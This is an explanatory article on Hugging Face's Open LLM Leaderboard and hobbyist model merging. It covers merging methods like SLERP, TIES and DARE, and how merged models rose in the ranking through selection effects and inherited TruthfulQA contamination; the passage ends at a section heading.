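# How hobbyist model merging on public leaderboards shaped safety norms for open AI models

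## What the Open LLM Leaderboard was and who used it

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models that the American company Hugging Face ran from May 2023 until 2025. It covered only models that anyone could download and ranked them by their average score on a fixed set of tests. At its height, many of the top models were merges, which hobbyists made by combining the weights of existing models, usually with no further training. People in the same community also made and shared models that do not refuse requests. Nobody was in charge of this work as a whole. Whatever order it had came from what members expected of one another, and the leaderboard was one of the places where they could enforce those expectations in public. Whether competing for rank also affected how they treated safety depends partly on what the ranking measured.

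### Open weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine which piece of text (or token) it predicts will come next. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A company can alter or switch off a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall weights it has published, because other people have copies.

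In pretraining, a developer trains a model on an enormous body of text, which is expensive and produces a base model that can continue a passage but doesn't converse well. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. It costs far less, and one person with one graphics card can fine-tune a small model. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model respond to harmful requests with a refusal. Since safety training only adjusts the weights, anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

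Hugging Face hosts open-weight models on the Hub, its public site for models and datasets. Authors can describe each model on a page called a model card, including its data, its licence and its parents (the models it was made from). Many authors left the card blank. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Interconnects' *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs* that the model a business needed was probably already on the Hub, without a card describing its training or abilities.

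### How the leaderboard began

The leaderboard started as an internal tool. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company's team for reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) had tried to reproduce published results and found it nearly impossible. Developers gave scores without code, and most had chosen prompts or test settings that favoured their own models. The team therefore tested every model on the same questions in the same order.

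Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, said in an interview for Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* that two members of that team, Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, picked the tests by noting which ones kept appearing in the major papers. If she is right, they chose the tests before there was a public contest to design for. The leaderboard's changelog, preserved in Hugging Face's *Add CHANGELOG* (2023), dates the public release to 10 May, though the interviewers put it in summer 2023. The leaderboard became popular so quickly that after about six weeks the company handed it to Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib, who had to turn a small research project into a service.

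Hugging Face evaluated models for free. A user submitted the name of a model on the Hub, and the job joined a queue to run on spare capacity in the company's research cluster. Leaderboard jobs had the lowest priority, so any in-house experiment could displace them. "It would be lost compute anyway," Fourrier told Latent Space. She said that renting a comparable machine publicly would cost about $100 an hour, and that an evaluation took two hours for a model with 7 billion weights and twenty hours for one with 70 billion. At that price, an evaluation would have cost about $200 for the smaller model and $2,000 for the larger one. Her timings date from mid-2024, when the company had just changed the tests, so they are a rough guide to the leaderboard's first year.

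### What the six benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The leaderboard opened with four: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. In November 2023, Fourrier announced three more, Winogrande, GSM8K and DROP, on which the maintainers had re-run over 2,000 models (clefourrier, 2023, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*). After about three weeks, the maintainers withdrew DROP, a reading test, which left six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* explains that the scoring software stopped reading an answer at the first full stop, including a decimal point, so no model got credit for a decimal number.

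| Benchmark | What it tests | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science | Multiple choice |
| HellaSwag | Common sense: the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | Multiple choice |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 fields, from the humanities to the sciences | Multiple choice |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | Multiple choice |
| Winogrande | Which of two words makes sense in a gap in a sentence | Multiple choice |
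| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems | Written answer |

The leaderboard ran on the Evaluation Harness, free testing software from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that on multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers and counts the most probable as its choice, so the model does not write a reply. On an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell, a model earns the point if it assigns a higher probability to the correct option, transporter proteins called GLUT4, than to the other three, even if it would have written something quite different on its own. Lambert explains that the tests work this way because weak models often cannot produce an answer in the required format. Details of the method can change the scores considerably. Meta's LLaMA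 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with the benchmark creators' code and 48.8% with the version of the harness that the leaderboard first used.

None of the six tests measures whether a model declines harmful requests. In five of them the model never writes a reply, so it has no chance to decline anything, and the sixth consists of school mathematics. Two models could earn the same average even if one refused every request for help with a crime and the other refused none. The archived results table from Hugging Face has no column for safety, though it has columns for the six scores, the licence, the size and the number of likes, and others headed "Merged" and "Flagged".

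TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety test, but it measures only whether a model repeats popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, presented 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans. A good score does not show whether a model will write a threatening letter on request, and a truthful answer to a dangerous question can do more harm than a false one.

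The maintainers thought some kinds of harm could be measured. Fourrier told Latent Space that red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving, suits crowdsourcing well because whether a model was toxic or revealed private information is a yes-or-no question. Hugging Face also hosted separate rankings for such problems. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes four of them, including one for trust and safety and one for the tendency to generate falsehoods. Their results did not affect a model's rank on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

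### Who submitted models, and what they wanted

By June 2024 the leaderboard had drawn more than 2 million unique visitors in ten months, and about 300,000 people a month were using it, according to Hugging Face. The company described those 300,000 as taking part "through submissions and discussions", but most must have come only to read, since Fourrier put the first version's whole output at roughly 7,400 models and 800 discussion threads. The launch post for the second version counts more than 7,500 models, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* gives a final total of over 11,000.

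Companies used the leaderboard for publicity. Nineteen days after the launch, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute celebrated its model's first place in a press release, *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023), which presented the result as earning the country a place in the generative AI field. A high rank could also help startups raise money. Fourrier said some wrote to thank the maintainers, crediting their position for a funding round. Research groups and much of the wider community used the free evaluations to compare new methods with the best open models.

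Individuals used the leaderboard mainly to get their models noticed. Lambert, who had worked on the leaderboard in its early days, asked in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* how else anyone would discover a model with almost no downloads from a maker they had never heard of. Many of these makers were anonymous Twitter accounts. When he asked what people did with such models, one answer was role-play, which none of the leaderboard's tests resembles.

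Anyone could submit anyone else's model to the leaderboard. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Queue is currently very slow*, a prolific model maker complained that someone else had submitted 11 of their models within a week, delaying the ones they did want tested. The same person said that they did not necessarily make models for leaderboards. Authors could apparently opt out by asking, since a December 2023 entry in the code history kept by Hugging Face (2023) adds the TigerBot models to a do-not-submit list at their authors' request. A model's presence in the table is therefore weak evidence that its maker was chasing a score, and any argument that the leaderboard drove what hobbyists built has to allow for that.

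The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis accused Hugging Face of using the leaderboard to trick the open-source movement into making models that were "useless for real usage". Lambert, who admitted his bias, replied in Interconnects that he doubted the ranking seriously misled anyone, and that companies with small AI teams knew its limits and used it as a starting point for their own tests. A reader commented that, in their experience, more people used leaderboards badly than well. Neither side had data on how visitors read the table. Some academics admired the format, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a university benchmark suite, cites the leaderboard's simplicity as its inspiration.

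### Three kinds of informal norm

An informal norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and that they enforce by praise, blame or exclusion, without law or contract. Three kinds matter for the history of merging.

Honesty about scores means not training a model on the test questions and then presenting the result as ability. This cheats rival makers and misleads people who choose a model by its rank. Credit to earlier authors means naming the models and datasets that went into a new one. People denied credit are usually members of the same community, so they are well placed to notice and complain. Avoiding harm to outsiders means taking some care over what strangers might do with a model. The person harmed may be the target of a scam who has no account on the Hub and never learns which model wrote the message.

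Users of the leaderboard could report a model, the maintainers could flag it, and its maker could respond in a public discussion. Hugging Face's *FAQ* gave two examples of models that could be flagged: one that had trained on the evaluation data, perhaps by accident, and one that copied another model without proper attribution. The list does not mention harmful output, although it ends in "etc." and so was not meant to be complete. The only precaution in the FAQ that resembles a safety rule protected Hugging Face itself. The company rejected models that needed their own custom code because it did not want to run just anything on its cluster. A later version of Hugging Face's *FAQ* keeps the same two examples and adds that the company recorded who submitted each model so that the community could hold people accountable. In Hugging Face's *About*, the maintainers said that visitors should "probably"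 ignore a flagged model.

Flagging was only partly informal, since a company owned the site and decided what the table displayed. But users did much of the work of finding suspect scores, unpaid. Lambert reported that some plotted the spread of MMLU scores for each model size to spot implausibly high results. The leaderboard had nothing comparable for harm. That alone does not prove indifference, because people may hold a norm that a site for test scores has no reason to administer and enforce it elsewhere, in the discussions attached to particular models or through the rules of the Hub.

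### Timeline

- 10 May 2023: Hugging Face opens the leaderboard to the public.
- 29 May 2023: The Technology Innovation Institute publicises Falcon 40B's first place.
- November 2023: Hugging Face adds Winogrande, GSM8K and DROP, and withdraws DROP about three weeks later.
- 19 December 2023: The maintainers add a check for merged models to the leaderboard's code.
- June 2024: A second version with six harder benchmarks replaces the first.
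- 2025: Hugging Face closes the leaderboard.

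## How two models are merged without training

To merge models, a program reads two or more files of weights that other people have trained, combines the numbers by a fixed formula and writes a new file, which runs like any other model. The program needs no training data, and its user doesn't need to know how the originals were trained. Lambert and Jacob Morrison, by then his colleague at the research institute AI2, reported that no other topic in AI had drawn such baffled reactions from so many brilliant people.

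### Why combining weights can work at all

Averaging two networks that were trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that performs badly. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have thousands of units. Two separately trained networks will almost never end up with the same order, so averaging them blends units that do unrelated jobs.

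Fine-tunes of one base model mostly avoid this problem because they start from the same weights, so each unit keeps roughly the same function it had in the base. Fine-tuning also changes the weights very little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that it usually changed a weight by no more than 0.002, whereas further pretraining could soon produce changes of around 0.03.

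The distance between two models limits how much damage averaging can do. Song and Zheng give a standard bound:

E(average) − ½(E₁ + E₂) ≤ (L / 8) × d²

Here E is a model's error, d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and L is a cap on how sharply the error curves. Halving the distance cuts the worst case to a quarter, but the bound gives no reason to expect the averaged model to outperform its parent models.

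Some experiments help explain why merging works. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP twice from the same starting weights, then measured the error across the plane containing the starting model and the two fine-tuned ones. The error formed a basin, and none of the three models was at its lowest point, so a mixture could have a lower error than any of them. For language models, Wolfe's *Model Merging* describes experiments with GPT-2 in which the error did not rise along a straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned models, but only if both came from the same pretrained weights.

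### Task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea on which most later methods build. A task vector is the list of changes that fine-tuning made, one number per weight. If B stands for the base weights and F for the fine-tuned weights, then:

T = F − B

Adding T back to the base reproduces the fine-tune. Subtracting it pushes the model away from whatever the fine-tuning taught. To merge several fine-tunes of one base, task arithmetic adds up their task vectors and multiplies the sum by a scaling factor, λ:

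M = B + λ(T₁ + T₂ + …)

Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base, 0.502 in one fine-tune and 0.504 in another. The changes are +0.002 and +0.004. With λ at 1 the merged weight is 0.506, and with λ at ½ it is 0.503, the average of the two fine-tunes. In general, averaging n fine-tunes of one base is the same as task arithmetic with λ at 1/n.

### Weighted averages and SLERP

A weighted average gives each parent a share, and the shares add up to one:

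M = wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂

With w at 0.75, the fine-tuned weights above would give 0.5025, closer to the first parent. Averaging every available model can score lower than using the best one alone. Wortsman and colleagues made 72 fine-tunes of CLIP and tested them on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The best single model scored 80.38%, and the average of all 72 scored 79.97%. What they called a greedy soup scored 81.03%. To make it, they started from the best model and added the others one at a time, keeping each only if the average did not get worse on images not used in the final test.

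SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats the two sets of weights as arrows and moves along an arc from one to the other instead of a straight line. For arrows of equal length separated by an angle Ω, the point a fraction t of the way along is:

M = (sin((1 − t)Ω) × F₁ + sin(tΩ) × F₂) / sin Ω

SLERP avoids the shrinkage that plain averaging causes when two arrows point in different directions. For example, the perpendicular arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while SLERP at the midpoint gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

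However, fine-tunes of the same base rarely point in very different directions, because the changes are small compared with the weights they share. If two arrows of equal length are ten degrees apart, their plain average keeps 99.6% of that length, so SLERP has almost nothing to correct. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly identical scores for the two methods when merging Llama 2's chat model with Meditron, a medical model from the same base. The plain average scored 48.44 on MMLU and 58.66 on HellaSwag, while the SLERP merge scored 47.97 and 58.67. Both merges beat both parents on all six benchmarks tested.

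SLERP can merge only two models at a time. Hobbyists often varied t from layer to layer. In one recipe in the automerger code on Hugging Face, the attention weights, which relate tokens to one another, shift from the first parent's values in the first layer to the second parent's in the last. The other large blocks of weights shift in the opposite direction.

### TIES and DARE

Plain averaging lets conflicting changes cancel out. If one fine-tune raised a weight and another lowered it by the same amount, the merge leaves it where it was, which may suit neither. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tried to prevent this in three steps:

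1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. If the total is positive, the positive direction wins.
3. Merge. Average only the changes that share the winning sign, ignoring zeros, then scale the result by λ and add it to the base.

Suppose three fine-tunes changed a weight by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5, and trimming keeps all three changes. Their plain mean is 0.1. The positive changes outweigh the negative one, 0.8 to 0.5, so the merge drops the negative change and averages the other two to get 0.4. Trimming helps when a weight matters to only one model. Changes of +0.6, +0.01 and −0.01 have a plain mean of 0.2, but trimming removes the two small ones, so the merge keeps the full 0.6.

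In tests on T5-base, an older, smaller language model, separate models fine-tuned for each task averaged 82.8. A single model merged with TIES averaged 73.9, and one made by plain averaging reached 65.9. TIES recovered nearly half of what averaging had lost, but separate models were still the better choice for anyone with room to keep them.

DARE, the method in *Super Mario*, discards changes at random. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

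T′ = 0 with probability p, otherwise T / (1 − p)

With p at 0.9, about nine in ten changes are set to zero and the rest are multiplied by ten. If ten weights had each changed by +0.001, on average one would now have changed by +0.010 and the others not at all, which leaves the total unchanged. Because a unit in a network adds up many inputs, its output stays roughly the same. The task vectors of different models, now mostly zeros, are also less likely to change the same weight when added together. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on test scores. Without the rescaling, removing just 30 or 40% noticeably hurt performance.

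They also used DARE to make a merge that ranked first among models with 7 billion parameters (7B models) on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hobbyists usually combined DARE with the sign vote from TIES and discarded far fewer changes than the theory allowed. *Mearge LLMs with mergekit*, a repost of a tutorial by the model maker Maxime Labonne, recommends keeping more than half of the changes because that seemed to give better results. The automerger recipe kept 53% of them.

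### Stacked layers and mixtures of experts

A frankenmerge leaves the weights as they are and stacks layers from different models. If P and Q each have 32 layers, one can run the first 24 layers of P and then the last 24 of Q:

P₁ → … → P₂₄ → Q₉ → … → Q₃₂

The result has 48 layers and is about 50% larger than either parent. Q's ninth layer was never trained on input from P's twenty-fourth, so the theory of basins and small distances does not explain why this should work. Some models built this way were popular anyway. The best known, Goliath-120b, combines layers from two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Goddard and colleagues note that companies used the same stacking as the first step in building SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B.

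A mixture of experts keeps several sets of weights side by side and sends each token to a few of them. A small component called a router assigns each expert a share g, and the layer outputs the weighted sum:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

If the router gives a medical expert a weight of 0.7 and a German-language expert 0.3, their outputs are combined in those proportions, which can change with the next token. Companies train the router and the experts together, but hobbyists built theirs from finished models and used sample prompts to set the router. An example in mergekit's guide on GitHub pairs a medical model with the phrase "As a doctor of medicine" and a German model with two German sentences. Morrison and Lambert objected to this use of the word "expert" because the developers of Mixtral, a mixture trained in the usual way, had found that its experts did not specialise in particular subjects.

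### From research to hobbyists

Researchers had averaged model weights for decades. Wolfe traces the merging of separately trained networks to the mid-1990s, when researchers wanted the benefit of several models while running only one. Morrison and Lambert found a related idea, averaging the successive states of a single calculation, in a 1988 paper. Interest revived in 2018 with stochastic weight averaging, which averages snapshots from one training run. By 2022, Wortsman and colleagues had set an ImageNet accuracy record of 90.94% by averaging separately fine-tuned models.

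Hobbyists began by merging image models. The earliest example that Morrison and Lambert cite is code from September 2022 for merging versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Most of these merges were for drawing anime, and many of the models on the Hub were pornographic. Morrison and Lambert quote a Reddit user who explained, "People do model merges because it's easy." The same discussion included a complaint that 90% of merges had become impossible to tell apart, and praise for the people doing new training as "the real heroes".

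Language models followed in mid-2023. Meta had released Llama 2 without its planned 34-billion-parameter version, and Charles Goddard, a programmer, tried to fill the gap by combining parts of two Llama models into one with 22 billion parameters. Goddard (2023), in *frankenllama 22b*, dated the script 20 July and warned that the output would need fine-tuning to be useful. A month later he created mergekit, a general tool that became the standard program for merging language models. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of software projects, lists its creation date as 21 August 2023. The Florida company Arcee AI took an interest in merging as merged models rose rapidly on the leaderboard, and Goddard went to work there. By 2024, according to Goddard and colleagues, people had used mergekit to make thousands of models. The program was still receiving updates in October 2026.

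### What a merge cost

Mergekit users don't need to program. They write a short settings file that names the parent models, each parent's share and the merging method. The program loads only the weights it needs for the current step, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics card. According to *mergekit colab*, a hobbyist's guide, two 7B models take up about 30 GB of disk space and the merged model another 15 GB. Merging them normally takes about 15 GB of memory, slightly more than Google's free Colab service offered, but the guide gets round this by processing the weights in smaller pieces. The arithmetic is simple, so much of the time is spent downloading the parents and uploading the result.

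Testing a merge could cost far more than making it, but Hugging Face did the testing for free. One author's collection of experimental merges, listed on Hugging Face's *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2* page, grew to 1,292 items, more models than anyone could have trained on a hobbyist's budget.

### The automerger

Because merging cost so little, Labonne automated the whole process. His automerger downloaded the leaderboard's results, picked two models at random from the top 20, merged them and published the result on the Hub. It then rented a consumer graphics card to run a separate set of benchmarks, waited three hours and started again, so it could make at most eight merges a day.

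The program followed some of the community's rules about credit. According to its code on Hugging Face, it excluded flagged models, labelled its output as a merge and listed the parents on the model card. If either parent's licence ruled out commercial use, the merge's licence did too. The code did not check how the parents were trained or whether they declined harmful requests. The automerger's account page on Hugging Face shows about 4,070 downloads for one of its merges, YamshadowExperiment28-7B.

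*A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, a blog post by kosti, collected the scores of 110 automatic merges, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE and the TIES sign vote. Neither method was clearly better, though DARE-TIES produced slightly more bad models. The most common base model, used 14 times, was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, which, judging by its name, was itself a merge. kosti did not compare the merges with their parent models, so the data cannot show whether merging improved anything.

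### How often a merge is an improvement

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) tested merging on models much like those a hobbyist would find. The researchers took four open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, and downloaded twelve fine-tunes of each from the Hub. The fine-tunes covered subjects including finance, medicine, Italian and home automation, and judging by their names, each set of twelve included at least one uncensored model. The researchers used mergekit to merge random selections of two to ten fine-tunes, with 15 selections of each size, and then all twelve together. They scored everything on sixteen benchmarks with the same testing software the leaderboard used.

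They tried six methods: task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock and three newer techniques. Model Stock pulls the average back towards the base model when the fine-tunes' weight changes conflict. The three newer techniques split those changes into their main directions before adjusting them. One of these, Subspace Boosting, is added to other methods, so it appears twice in the results. The results show changes in average accuracy, in percentage points.

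| Method | Two models: share beating the base | Two models: average change | Twelve models: share beating the base | Twelve models: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% | −0.02 | 100% | +1.02 |
| TIES | 78% | +0.11 | 75% | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53% | +0.02 | 100% | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | −1.41 | 0% | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33% | −0.47 | 0% | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23% | −4.52 | 100% | +1.07 |
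| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 72% | +0.06 | 100% | +0.36 |

Merging two models by task arithmetic beat the base model about half the time. Merging four beat it 88% of the time, and merging six or more always did, but the average gain never went much above one point. The twelve-model figures come from only four merges, one per base. Merging still did better than picking one fine-tune at random, since only 25% of the individual fine-tunes beat their own base, and they scored 1.11 points below it on average.

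The researchers' version of task arithmetic was in effect a plain average, because mergekit by default divides the summed changes by the number of models. The simplest merging method therefore gave the most dependable gains. Hitit and colleagues attribute this to the task vectors being nearly perpendicular. Averaging twelve perpendicular changes of equal size leaves a change only 29% as large, so the merged model stays close to the base and has little risk of getting much worse. TIES prevents much of this cancellation by design, which helps when the conflicting changes encode real skills but may preserve noise when the fine-tunes are chosen at random.

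The study is less useful for judging whether a merge beats its best parent. Hitit and colleagues compared each task-arithmetic merge with the best of all twelve fine-tunes rather than its own best parent. They report that two-model merges beat that fine-tune 52% of the time, by an average of 0.08 points, and twelve-model merges 75% of the time, by 1.13 points. But the same table shows 44% of the individual fine-tunes beating the best fine-tune, which is impossible. For Qwen3 4B, the "best" fine-tune scores 54.5 and the base model 55.3, although a quarter of the fine-tunes reportedly beat the base. The merges must have been compared with a weaker model than the best fine-tune, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of merging.

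The leaderboard made merging look much more successful than it was. The Hugging Face model card for *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, for example, presents a simple SLERP merge as the best 7B model in the ranking. Selection explains part of the difference. If a random two-model merge has a 49% chance of beating its base, someone who makes five independent merges has about a 97% chance that at least one will, and can submit only that one. Visitors saw the top of the table but not the merges that people had deleted or never uploaded. Some of the high scores also came from contamination inherited from the parent models.

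Hobbyists may have had better odds than the study suggests. They chose their parent models, often from the top of the ranking, while Hitit and colleagues drew theirs at random. When the researchers merged three chosen mathematics models with three medical ones, the result did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's specialists alone. The study also started from models that Meta and Alibaba had already fine-tuned for conversation, which left less room for improvement than the raw base models many hobbyists built on in 2023. The researchers did not test SLERP, DARE or frankenmerges, although for two closely related models SLERP gives nearly the same result as averaging, which produced neither a gain nor a loss overall in the study.

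## How merged models reached the top and why their scores misled

Hitit and colleagues found that merging two random models brings no gain on average, yet merged models led the 7B ranking for much of the winter of 2023–24. A merge could outscore its parents because it really was better, because its author had kept the luckiest of many attempts, or because someone had trained one of its ancestors on the test questions. All three raise the same average score, so readers could not tell from the table which had happened.

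### The loop

The recipe for a leading model was short:

1. Look up the best two models of the same size and family.
2. Merge them with mergekit.
3. Upload the result and submit it to the leaderboard for a free evaluation.
4. If it ranks above its parents, other people use it as a parent for their own merges.

Jan, the maker of a free desktop chat program, documented two rounds of merging on its model cards. In the first, it combined Mistral AI's chat model with the two best models of 12 December 2023, Marcoroni-7B-v3 and go-bruins-v2. Another model maker, Trong-Hieu Nguyen-Mau, merged the same pair. His merge was the best 7B model on the leaderboard that day and sixth overall, according to *v1olet marcoroni go bruins merge 7B*, a page about the model from the hosting company Featherless.

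Two days later, new models led the leaderboard. Jan's team made *trinity-v1* by using SLERP to merge LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO and GreenNodeLM-7B-v1olet, which it described as the best models of 14 December. Featherless' *rwitz2/go-bruins-v2.1.1* (2023) also dates go-bruins-v2.1.1, a fine-tune of trinity-v1, to 14 December. The Hub now lists five merges with trinity-v1 as a parent.

The margins were small. These are the leaderboard scores that trinity-v1's card and the card for *LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO* give for the merge and one of its parents:

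| Benchmark | LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO | trinity-v1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 70.48 | 72.27 | +1.79 |
| HellaSwag | 87.97 | 88.36 | +0.39 |
| MMLU | 65.08 | 65.20 | +0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.83 | 69.31 | +0.48 |
| Winogrande | 82.08 | 82.00 | −0.08 |
| GSM8K | 69.07 | 71.65 | +2.58 |
| Average | 73.92 | 74.80 | +0.88 |

Nearly half of the merge's lead came from GSM8K, where 2.58 points means about 34 more correct answers out of 1,319.

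People could take part in the loop without looking at a parent's training data or asking the model a single question. The loop also continued after Hugging Face replaced the first set of benchmarks with harder tests. PromptLayer's *Lamarckvergence-14B* describes a SLERP merge that ranked first among models of up to 15 billion parameters in February 2025, eight months after the switch.

### What a high rank brought

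A high rank on the leaderboard brought attention, though no prize money, because the leaderboard had become what Latent Space called the "de facto standard" for measuring open models, and people looking for a model started at the top. The model card for LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO had three fire emojis and two screenshots alongside the announcement that it ranked third overall and first among 7B models.

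Marcoroni-7B-v3 attracted sudden attention before its developers had written a proper model card. In the discussion *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, they explained that they had copied the card from the previous version to save time. When they noticed that other people had submitted the model and that it was ranking high, they hurried to write a proper card because strangers would now read it.

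Download counts weakly support the same conclusion. On a page listing Jan's *Trinity* models, trinity-v1 has about 3,320 downloads, while its successors v1.1 and v1.2 have 2 and 17. The successors had less time to collect downloads, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the ranking.

### The best of many tries

Some of the improvement was probably real. Merging can combine the skills of well-chosen parent models, and several users preferred the new merges to any model they had run before. But even the twelve-model merges in the study by Hitit and colleagues gained only about one point over their base models, and a lead of that size can also come from chance.

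A test score depends partly on luck because a test contains only a sample of the questions its authors could have written. For a model that gets 72% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the luck) is:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1319) ≈ 1.2 points

The same calculation for trinity-v1's other scores gives errors from about 0.3 points on HellaSwag to 1.6 on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. Averaging the six tests partly cancels these errors, leaving an error of a little under half a point.

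Suppose a hobbyist makes 100 equally good merges with independent scoring errors. If the standard error is 0.5 points, most will score within half a point of their true ability. But the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the top merge will score about 1.25 points above its true ability. The hobbyist needs to submit only that one.

| Equal variants tried | Expected excess of the best one, in standard errors | In points on the average |
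|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

By this estimate, trying about fifteen variants would be enough to produce a lead like trinity-v1's by luck alone. The number of variants Jan tried is unknown.

In practice the gain is smaller, because the variants are not independent. They all answer the same questions, and merges of the same parents mostly get the same ones right. Shared luck raises all their scores equally, so it doesn't add to the best one's lead. If a fraction r of the variance is shared, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). With three quarters shared, the best of 100 gains about 0.6 points instead of 1.25.

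However, the loop could let luck build up over generations. The questions stayed the same each round, so a model that happened to get one right would get it right every time. A merge with very similar weights would probably get it right too, so anyone who started from last week's winners inherited some of their luck. No one person had to make 100 variants, because thousands of people's models were competing for the same few places at the top.

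### How TruthfulQA got into the family tree

Contamination, or training on the test questions, can raise a score without luck. If a model gains five points on TruthfulQA this way, its six-test average rises by 5/6, or about 0.8 points. That is as much as the best of ten independent tries would gain. Any merge that includes the contaminated model can inherit the increase.

In December 2023, a volunteer reported in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that two popular training datasets contained TruthfulQA questions. Hobbyists used both for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model to favour the better of two answers to a question. The contamination was visible in Nectar's own data, where a field recording each question's source named TruthfulQA for some of them. Nathan Lambert, posting as natolambert, had already warned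 the maintainers about the other dataset in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He noted that Zephyr-7b-beta, Hugging Face's own chat model, had been trained on it.

LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO was fine-tuned with DPO on the Nectar dataset. A participant in the Marcoroni discussion reported that this training raised its TruthfulQA score from 63.95 to 68.83. The increase added 0.81 points to its average score in the week it took first place among 7B models.

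Its ancestors were probably contaminated too. It started from *LeoScorpius 7B*, itself a merge, whose card gives two incompatible accounts of its parents. The description lists one pair, and the settings file below it lists another, Marcoroni-7B-v3 and MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. If the settings file is right, Nectar had already entered the lineage through Marcoroni, which was trained on Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback. Marcoroni's makers said they had removed possible duplicates first.

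A user called kno10 later followed the line forward from Nectar in a Hugging Face discussion about MistralTrix-v1:

TruthfulQA → Nectar or UltraFeedback → LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO → trinity-v1 → go-bruins-v2.1.1 → quantum-dpo-v0.1 → GML-Mistral-merged → MistralTrix-v1

One link is doubtful because the card for GML-Mistral-merged lists a parent called quantum-v0.01, which kno10 seems to have treated as the same model as quantum-dpo-v0.1. The maintainers had flagged quantum-v0.01 as well, but Fourrier could not find the original reason. Nobody in the discussion had tested MistralTrix itself.

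Its author, CultriX, had fine-tuned GML-Mistral-merged for about an hour on a rented graphics card and did not know that the data further back might be contaminated. CultriX pointed out that GML-Mistral-merged also did well on a different set of tests, which did not include GSM8K. That is a weak defence, because those tests, from Nous Research, include TruthfulQA, as the results on another merge's Hugging Face page show. CultriX also wondered how many models on the leaderboard would turn out to have some contaminated data far enough back in their ancestry.

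A participant in the Nectar discussion described how the problem had spread. People merged the highest-scoring models, which were the contaminated ones, to get a slightly higher score. Some then fine-tuned the result on more contaminated data, and others merged those models in turn. By then there were merges of merges that drew on eight or more models. The volunteer's first list had ten suspect models from the top 20 whose origins could be traced. Two came off the list when someone pointed out that SOLAR, the model both were derived from, had used a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback.

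A higher TruthfulQA score may have a cause other than contamination. Phil337, a user who ran a private test on many of these models, first thought Marcoroni's five-point gain was impossible unless the model had seen the test questions. Phil337 later suggested that fine-tuning a merge seemed to make it more stubborn, so that it relied less on what the base model had absorbed from the internet. Because TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating popular errors, such a model might score higher without having seen the questions.

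### How the maintainers tested for contamination

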